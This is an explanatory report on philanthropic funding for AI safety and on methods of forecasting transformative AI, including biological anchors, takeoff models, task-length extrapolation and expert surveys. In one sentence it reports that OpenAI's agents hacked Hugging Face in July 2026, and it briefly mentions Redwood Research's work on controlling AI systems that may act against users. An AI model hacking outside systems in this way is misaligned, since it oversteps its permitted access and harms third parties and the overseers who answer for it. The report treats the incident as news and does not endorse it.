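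In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because he would rather build organisations that could grow later. By September, however, it was on course to almost triple, with $352 million committed in August alone. Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for spending now rather than saving. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, judging by the progress of AI models, the spread of coding agents and the revenue of AI companies. They also expect much more money from other donors soon, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well.

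The organisation has reduced its grant review to spend faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, staff approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will research how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Quick decisions make sense if transformative AI is close, but fewer people then examine each choice by a funder with great influence over the field.

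In October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" programme "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that the old name had led some people to think the funder opposed AI in general. Most of the work it funds still aims to prevent catastrophes, but the new name leaves room for projects that pursue AI's benefits. In November, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving to reflect its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors provided over $200 million in 2025, out of more than $1 billion across all causes.

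The meaning of the term shifted slightly as well. Karnofsky's rough definition required AI that "precipitates" a historic transition, while Berger and Oehlsen describe systems "capable of driving" one. Under their wording, a system could qualify before causing such a transition.

The organisation divides its present strategy into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, through forecasts, risk analysis, journalism and tests for dangerous abilities. Berger and Oehlsen argue that this is necessary because even the companies that build advanced models can't fully predict what those models will be able to do. Safeguards include technical methods for controlling AI systems, protection against theft of the models, and rules for companies. Capacity means having enough trained people and strong institutions to do the work.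 Most of the organisation's AI teams plan for both early and late arrival of transformative AI, but since 2025 one team has concentrated on what to do if it comes within a few years.

### Paying for measurement and for disagreement

The visibility work includes direct grants to organisations that track AI. Coefficient Giving is granting $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI models and the resources behind them. It describes this as more than double its support over the previous four years, which means average annual funding is rising from less than $8.5 million to about $23 million. The money will help Epoch roughly triple its capacity and start new programmes on the economics of AI.

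In 2024 the funder also spent roughly $25 million on tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Berger reports that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests to check whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic. The same year, Open Philanthropy set up a separate forecasting programme. The funder's grantees have also included Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus.

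Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Redwood isn't mainly a tracker, but OpenAI brought it in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and Redwood's chief scientist took part. Funding such teams in advance helps AI companies find skilled outside examiners at short notice.

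Coefficient Giving uses such measurements itself. Its March 2026 letter cites Epoch's index of AI capabilities and METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete as evidence that progress is not slowing. In the letter, Berger concedes that people who expected AGI soon had been making more accurate predictions than he had. It is sensible for a funder to use the data it pays for, but if Epoch's index overstated progress, the funder might conclude that time was short and spend more, including on Epoch. Checks by people independent of the funder and the groups it supports are therefore especially useful.

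Open Philanthropy has offered money for some of those checks. In 2023 it ran a contest for essays that would influence its views on AI risk. According to Berger and Oehlsen, the top prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged their thinking at the time. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had announced a similar contest in 2022, with prizes for arguments against its own AI forecasts. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed later that year.

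Contests like these can bring in arguments that a funder's own staff would not have made. They are still a limited check, because the funder chooses the questions and the winners, and its forecast can stay the same even when a paper challenges its thinking.

### Other sources of money

Most other funders in the field are much smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund made over 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. In 2026 EA Funds, an effective altruism grantmaker, closed that fund and opened the Transformative AI Fund, which started with a full-time team and about $1 million. The new fund will mainly support technical safety and AI governance, along with related work such as forecasting. Most of its grants will be below $150,000, and it doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million for the foreseeable future.

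EA Funds believes that a lot of money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it. Small early grants could help new ones get started, since $25,000 can determine whether a founder runs a trial. The fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few large successes to make up for the rest. It also accepts applications from anyone, which may bring in ideas that larger funders wouldn't think to ask for.

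Governments and companies also fund this work. The UK's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems act as intended. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the project has £27 million for some 60 projects. Its backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, several charities, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI gave $7.5 million and, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, said its money would not influence funding decisions. Having many backers makes the project less dependent on any one of them, but several build or sell the technology that the researchers study.

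### Dependence on one funder

If the same funder supports many trackers, they may look more independent than they are. Even if the funder never tells researchers what to conclude, grantees may avoid criticising people who could fund them next year, and the funder may repeatedly choose people who share its views. Agreement among five such groups on a short timeline is then weaker evidence than agreement among five groups that came to the subject separately.

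Coefficient Giving chooses among the proposals it receives, but it also does what its recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum calls "active grantmaking". Its staff identify a gap, design an organisation to fill it, look for a suitable founder and persuade that person to take the money. One gap they list is the need for a better system for recording AI incidents, which would be a form of tracking. They use active grantmaking because few people apply to do most of the work they want done. That is a good reason, but the practice still gives the funder a say in which trackers exist and what they track.

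Staff also move between the funder and the groups it works with. Three of Coefficient's longest-serving AI strategists left in 2025, and Berger's letter names METR and Forethought, a research group, as excellent homes for the kind of work the three did. He was glad that more places now do that work, some of it with Coefficient's support. Coefficient also funds some journalists who might examine these relationships. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, states that Coefficient is its main funder.

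Berger and Oehlsen reply that they deliberately support people who disagree with them and with one another. They mention two papers, both from groups Coefficient had funded, on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from the research organisation RAND, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. In his letter, Berger also warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". The organisation is trying to bring in more donors.

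The two papers are good evidence that a grantee can publish an inconvenient result. They don't rule out bias in which questions get funded, and other donors won't do much to correct that bias if they rely on Coefficient's advice. Readers are better protected when trackers publish their data and methods, because critics unconnected to the funder can then check the results. This works well for Epoch's public data, but less well for a confidential investigation inside an AI company.

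### Dependence on AI wealth

Two of Karnofsky's three technical advisers on the 2016 estimate, Dario Amodei and Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions* reports that Karnofsky now works there too, and that he is married to Daniela Amodei, another co-founder and Dario's sister. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India put the stake at about $500 million in November 2025, and reports that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year. Tuna said they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Any large return will go to philanthropy, so the couple will not profit personally, but their giving could still grow if Anthropic does well.

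Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. If the founders gave 1% of the $112 billion to AI safety in a year, that would roughly match everything Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But their money may go to other causes, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

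The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit that organised a public statement against Anthropic just before the share sale. Its *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claims that Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety work and that researchers therefore already hesitate to criticise the company. The claim about funding doesn't fit the published figures. About four-fifths of the money that Coefficient directed in 2025 came from Good Ventures, whose wealth comes mainly from Facebook, and Anthropic's founders have not yet paid most of their pledges. The worry about criticism is harder to dismiss, because a researcher who hopes for a grant from the founders next year has a reason to be careful now.

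The amount of money available is also uncertain. Stan argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value them. Berger has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Transformer valued the Anthropic founders' pledges at $37.8 billion early in 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion, so their value roughly tripled within a year, and it could fall as quickly.

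In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Pledges worth $112 billion would fall to about $22 billion. One person he consulted guessed the chance of such a crash was above 10%. Chen suspects Moskovitz's wealth is also heavily exposed to AI, so Coefficient might have to cut back at the same time as the newer donors.

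Another of Chen's commenters suggests that this might not matter much, because AI safety money would be worth less if AI progress had slowed. That would be true of some projects, but share prices can fall because of debt, competition or disappointing profits while AI systems keep improving. Governments and funders would then need good measurements to tell a financial crash from a real slowdown, and the organizations that track AI might have less money to produce those measurements. Multi-year grants, such as Epoch's, give some protection against this, as would money from sources that don't rise and fall with AI shares.

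## Forecasts built from computing power

Ajeya Cotra based Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast on a comparison between computers and brains, although her colleague Karnofsky had thought in 2016 that he could infer very little about AI from such a comparison. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated when an AI project would be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative model, meaning one that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. She shared the report, usually known as Bio Anchors, as a work in progress and not as the funder's official view. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that treating compute as a key bottleneck let her work with a measurable quantity.

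### From the brain to a date

Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. She assumed a transformative model would need ten times as many, because AI designs might be less efficient than brains. Neural networks tend to have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. From that ratio she inferred that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

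She then estimated what it would take to train such a model:

training compute = operations per second of thought × seconds of thought per training example × number of examples

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the middle term, which she called the "effective horizon length". A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback after about a second of thought. A model that learns by carrying out whole research projects might need months of thought before getting feedback. If the model needs 22 trillion examples, roughly the report's median, training takes about 2 × 10²⁹ operations with examples one second long, 8 × 10³² with examples an hour long, and 7 × 10³⁶ with examples a year long.

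A model may not need long training examples to learn a long task. Karnofsky, who wrote a plain-language summary of the report, pointed out that a model trained only to add a good next sentence could write a whole essay by repeating that step. Nobody knew whether scientific research could be divided up in the same way, so Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons separately. Her median estimates of the compute required ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations across the three horizons. She added three more anchors and gave each a probability of being the best guide to the compute required with 2020's methods.

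| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes an amount related to what one brain computes while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
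| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | It takes about as much as all our ancestors' nervous systems computed | 10% |
| None of these | It takes more than the evolution anchor implies | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are easy to reconstruct. A brain does about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, which is about a billion seconds. Cotra centred the lifetime anchor about a thousand times higher and still thought it unlikely, because AI models need far more examples than people do to learn a comparable skill. For the evolution anchor, she used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a second for all our ancestors together, which comes to about 10⁴¹ over a billion years.

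She thought evolution had probably used computation wastefully. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ operations in training, which on this measure is less than one second of evolution. If evolution were the right comparison, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as a tiny early jellyfish.

Cotra also ruled out requirements below 10²³ operations and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have already built a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic impact. This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

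The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism, summarised in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, concerned the report's "ecumenical" approach. How a forecaster combines the anchors affects the answer. Suppose two equally weighted anchors point to 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Treating them as rival theories, as Cotra did, gives a combined standard deviation of about four orders of magnitude, while treating them as two rough measurements of the same thing gives only 1.4. Cotra's method seems better here, because the anchors rest on conflicting assumptions about how learning works and averaging them would produce false precision.

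Cotra's last step was to estimate when a project could afford the training, by forecasting the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount that companies or governments would spend on one training run. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that she put most of her work into the compute requirement and spent relatively little time on these three forecasts.

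The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Biological Anchors*, gives the probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's summary gives slightly later dates, with more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Both sets of figures are based on when the compute becomes affordable, as *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* makes clear for the 2052 figure. Cotra expected the model to overestimate the probability for the next few years, when data and safety testing might hold projects back even if they could pay for the compute. She expected it to underestimate the probability for dates more than 50 years away, because researchers would probably have found another route by then.

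### Cotra's earlier dates

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040 in two years.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If that made the field progress ten times as fast, the final ten years of work towards an AI scientist would take one year. She also thought that models could learn to do AI research from fairly short examples, which reduced the compute she expected them to need.

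Some evidence pointed to a later date. Cotra was surprised that companies hadn't done more to sell language models, and took this as a small sign that the models were less impressive than they seemed or harder to turn into useful products. A result known as Chinchilla had also shown that language models are trained most efficiently on more data, relative to their size, than researchers had believed. Cotra's method set the model's size by comparison with the brain and then calculated how much data it needed, so the result raised her estimate of the compute required. One commenter found it odd that a discovery about training models more efficiently made transformative AI look further away. That's a fair objection, because a developer only wants a certain level of ability and has no reason to insist on a brain-sized model.

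Another commenter noticed that Cotra's probabilities implied a 3.75% chance a year of transformative AI arriving between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training could rise quickly from a low base but would be hard to keep increasing once a single run cost tens of billions of dollars. If the spending boom ended without producing transformative AI, the chance in each later year would be lower. The commenter accepted the reasoning but doubted that anyone could know the slowdown would come around 2040.

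### How much each assumption matters

Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that this figure grows fivefold every year. The waiting time is then

years = log(compute required ÷ compute of the present run) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Developers would reach 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times the present run, in about 4.7 years, and 10³⁶ operations, 2 billion times the present run, in about 13.3 years. Raising the estimate of what transformative AI requires by a factor of a million therefore delays its forecast arrival by less than nine years.

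The growth rate of computing power can matter as much to a forecast as the amount required. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares forecast and actual growth in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. The forecasts implied growth of 3.6 times a year, but the actual rate was about 10.7 times.

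| Yearly growth | Years to reach 10³⁰ | Years to reach 10³⁶ | Delay for each extra factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 5.9 | 16.7 | 1.8 years |
| 5 times | 4.7 | 13.3 | 1.4 years |
| 10.7 times | 3.2 | 9.0 | 1.0 year |

This calculation leaves out the cost of the computing power. Suppose the present run costs $500 million and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation every year. The 10³⁰ run would then cost about $200 billion, which is enormous but imaginable. The 10³⁶ run would cost about a hundred times the annual output of the world economy, so growth in the size of runs would have to slow long before anyone reached it. Cotra's model accounted for this by capping a project's spending at 1% of GDP.

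Better algorithms shorten the waits, because they reduce the computation a given ability requires. If the requirement falls by two-thirds every year while training runs grow fivefold, the waits drop to 2.8 and 7.9 years. The calculation also assumes that developers can find enough data, chips and electricity, and that a model trained with the required compute will work. Even if it does, the economy may take years to change.

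### When AI speeds up AI research

Constant growth is a poor assumption if AI starts to do the research that improves AI. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, centred his 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, on this feedback. According to Open Philanthropy, his median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate 100%.

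*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's work, describes his model as a simulation of the world economy, including hardware and software research and AI training. As AI systems improve, they take over more cognitive work, including some of the research. Researchers and AI systems together produce better chips and algorithms sooner, and developers use these to train still better systems.

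The most important parameter is Davidson's "FLOP gap", the ratio between the compute needed to reach 100% and the compute needed to reach 20%. Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, developers need 5.7 years to cross it. If, from the halfway point, AI lets them make a year's progress in six months, the whole crossing takes 4.3 years. In Davidson's model, the help from AI increases gradually, so the last part of the transition is the fastest.

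Adding this feedback also moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Trent Kannegieter studied the report and gave Davidson five arguments for later dates. Davidson considered it a significant weakness that he had not modelled companies' profit motives for investing in AI research and large training runs. He had also left out the delays while people move to new work after AI takes over their old tasks, though he expected these to matter more for the general economy than for AI research.

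A more basic doubt is whether human labour is what holds AI research back. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update argued that many of the notable recent results had come from fairly simple methods and huge amounts of computation. If researchers are mostly waiting for computers to finish their experiments, a thousand automated researchers would have to wait too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that experiments and training runs would slow progress. It argues that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even without more hardware. Forecasters who agree about computing trends can therefore expect very different transitions to transformative AI if they disagree on this question.

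### Yudkowsky's objection

Some critics thought the whole comparison with biology was a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has worked on AI risk since the 1990s, made this case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), using an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters. He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain does 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and he expected strong AI then. He was almost exactly right about the supercomputers, but strong AI didn't appear.

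Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they have little idea how to measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. Ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the prediction.

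He argued that the brain is a poor guide to the missing quantity, using its energy use as an example. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everybody knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation in different ways, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they understand less about it. He was also suspicious of Cotra's median because it was 30 years away. Under a half-serious rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always place strong AI 30 years in the future.

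Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions Cotra didn't make. In an earlier essay on his blog, Cold Takes, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he had interpreted Cotra as describing one crude and very expensive way to build transformative AI and estimating when someone could afford it. By then, somebody would probably have built it that way or found a cheaper way. On this interpretation, her date is a soft upper limit. If someone found a better method, her date would be too late, but her reasoning would still hold.

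He was also less impressed by Platt's rule. His own median was 40 years away, and some people who had read the same report had medians of 15 years or less. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast. If transformative AI arrives by the middle of this century, Moravec's date looks fairly good for its time, since most people then ignored the possibility altogether.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about an upper limit and answered that it holds only if the crude method works at all. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop producing improvements not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky's side has held up better on this point, because developers have since gone much further with methods descended from GPT-3's, although they have also added new kinds of training.

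The comparison with 20 watts is also weaker than it looks, because researchers had scaling laws for compute and nothing similar for energy. But scaling laws don't show what level of performance would transform the world. Cotra used the brain to estimate that, and Yudkowsky's objection still applies to that step. An upper limit is also a strange basis for a central estimate. Cotra dealt with this by adjusting towards later dates, partly because she thought dramatic claims carry a burden of proof. A planner who accepts Karnofsky's reading should therefore take seriously the need to prepare for dates well before the median.

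### Which inputs proved wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's updated version of Bio Anchors with Epoch's data on what had happened since 2020. Astral Codex Ten reports his findings and applies most of them to Cotra's forecast as well. Both forecasters were nearly right about how much companies would be willing to spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Neither had allowed for longer training runs, which also increased the compute used to train each model.

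The forecast's largest error was about algorithmic efficiency, which roughly tripled each year instead of improving by the predicted 30% or so. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the predicted growth of 3.6 times a year and the actual growth of 10.7 times.

Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on algorithms. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can directly improve their results on a narrow test but not on a task that no machine has yet done. Even without her adjustment, the study implied an improvement of about 70% a year, far below the actual rate. According to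 Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent rate varies by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy, so researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the estimated date for AGI became 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as good news for forecasting, because correcting a few inputs was enough to bring the model into line with current opinion. The date could still be wrong, because although Crox could check the growth rates, nobody can yet check how much compute transformative AI requires. If Cotra's requirement was too low, correcting the growth rate alone would make the forecast too early.

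Astral Codex Ten also considers the shortest-horizon anchor disproved, because AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the examples it learns from. Cotra's horizon was the length of the examples, and she thought a model might learn from short ones and then carry out long tasks. Language models that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now do work that takes a person hours, which if anything supports her short-horizon view.

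The report's range of dates was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, identified one cause when he criticised Cotra for using single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. Her distribution covered more than 20 orders of magnitude of required compute, but a reader who doubted the 30% figure had to change it by hand. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the model seemed complicated but depended on one or two parameters. He concentrated on the falling price of computing and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside, although they turned out to matter more.

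### From compute to task length

Some later forecasters still used compute but no longer based their estimates on the human brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the compute required from the performance of AI models, then projects trends in algorithms, investment and hardware much as Cotra did. With its default settings, it gives a high chance of transformative AI by about mid-century.

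Other forecasts start from what AI can already do. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of very rapid AI progress supported by forecasting models. The group released a successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its forecasts rely heavily on task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the work an AI can complete. In 2026 the group has also considered how much AI speeds up coding and how quickly AI companies' revenue is growing. Forecasters can update these figures every few months without knowing how much a brain computes.

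Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates from the length of tasks AI can complete. If that length doubles every 170 days, AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Redwood's forecaster thought automation might begin to speed up AI research substantially at that point.

Four years is about 8.6 doublings at that rate. The wait would fall to 2.8 years if each doubling took 120 days, or if the first took 170 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, task length would become infinite after 4.7 years, so the assumption can't hold indefinitely. Redwood's forecaster had little confidence in a four-year extrapolation, because growth in compute would probably slow towards the end of the period, while improvement in task length might speed up.

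These forecasters still have to choose a threshold for task length. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project guessed that AI would begin seriously improving itself when it could handle tasks that take between a few weeks and a few months. An eightfold disagreement about the threshold is three doublings, or about 1.4 years at Redwood's rate. This is much less than the disagreement between Cotra's anchors, but only if the test tasks are a good guide to real work.

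In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) found many problems with the forecast's models. The AI Futures Project had updated its model that month, but titotal thought the new version answered only some of his objections and left most unanswered. In a discussion of the critique, one commenter replied that the forecast does try to allow for the difference between tidy software tasks, which a computer can mark automatically, and the rest of a programmer's work, but conceded that the allowance might be too small.

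The *AI 2027* models also forecast a narrower event than Cotra's did: the arrival of a "superhuman coder" that would automate the programming in AI research. A planner who wants a date for transformative AI has to add the time it would take to automate the rest of that research, and then the time it would take better AI to change the world outside the laboratory. These steps could take months if the feedback Davidson described is strong, or many years if experiments and the wider economy slow them down.

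## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

A forecast like Cotra's depends on one person's model. Surveys and forecasting panels collect predicted dates from hundreds or thousands of people, who can reason however they like, and repeat the questions to see how opinion changes. Their results can differ by decades depending on who answers and how the organisers word the question.

### Surveys of AI researchers

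AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it contacted authors from two machine learning conferences. For the latest, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five conferences or in one journal. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

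| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for high-level machine intelligence | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures and the 2061 date come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The article gives 2059, not 2060, for the 2022 survey.

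AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other surveys define the term less strictly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, defines it as machines doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

The dates in the table come from averaging respondents' forecasts, so they are not a typical respondent's dates. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some people gave the probability of reaching the milestone by certain years, and others gave the years by which they thought the probability would reach certain levels. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Suppose three researchers give 75%, 50% and 5% chances of the milestone by 2045. The middle researcher's 50% year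 is 2045, but the average chance by then is 43%, so the group's 50% year is later. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT came out. Some of the change could be due to different people answering each survey. To check for this, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also contacted participants from earlier surveys so it could compare the same researchers' answers over time.

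### The effect of wording

AI Impacts asked some respondents about full automation of labour, meaning that people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2047. They gave a 50% chance of full automation, meaning machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply, only by 2116. Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that this gap makes no sense and that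 researchers were probably thinking more clearly about the earlier date.

The preceding questions may explain part of the difference. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts still finds the size of the gap, 56 years in the latest survey, unclear.

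Answers about catastrophe were less sensitive to wording than the dates were. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, three of four versions of a question about human extinction or a similar outcome produced a median of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. Because the dates varied more, a planner who quotes 2042 as the experts' date should also mention 2098.

### Who answers

The 2014 survey that Karnofsky found most useful had a selection problem. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from a conference on AGI. People who attend such a conference probably find AGI more plausible than most AI researchers do.

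AI Impacts invites authors from the whole field, but about nine in ten didn't respond in 2024. In 2023 it found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias from the differences it could observe less likely, but it doesn't show what the people who didn't respond think about AI. If researchers who expected fast progress were twice as likely to respond as others, they could make up 40% of the sample but only 25% of the field. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion, one critic suggested inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each about $100 to increase the response rate.

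Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses. Their staff may expect much faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of staff expected that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half the staff expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's employees see its models early, but they also chose to join a company that expects rapid progress, and many own shares in it.

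*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a version of AI Impacts' extinction question, compared with about 5% among researchers in the field. Some of that difference may come from changes to the question and the two years between the surveys.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

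The Forecasting Research Institute, which has received money from Coefficient Giving, asks specialists to forecast alongside "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In its 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute judged these forecasts partly by how well participants predicted one another's. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as near 3%, but that was the specialists' median, and the superforecasters' median was below 1%.

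The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. In that survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets both of these conditions:

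- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

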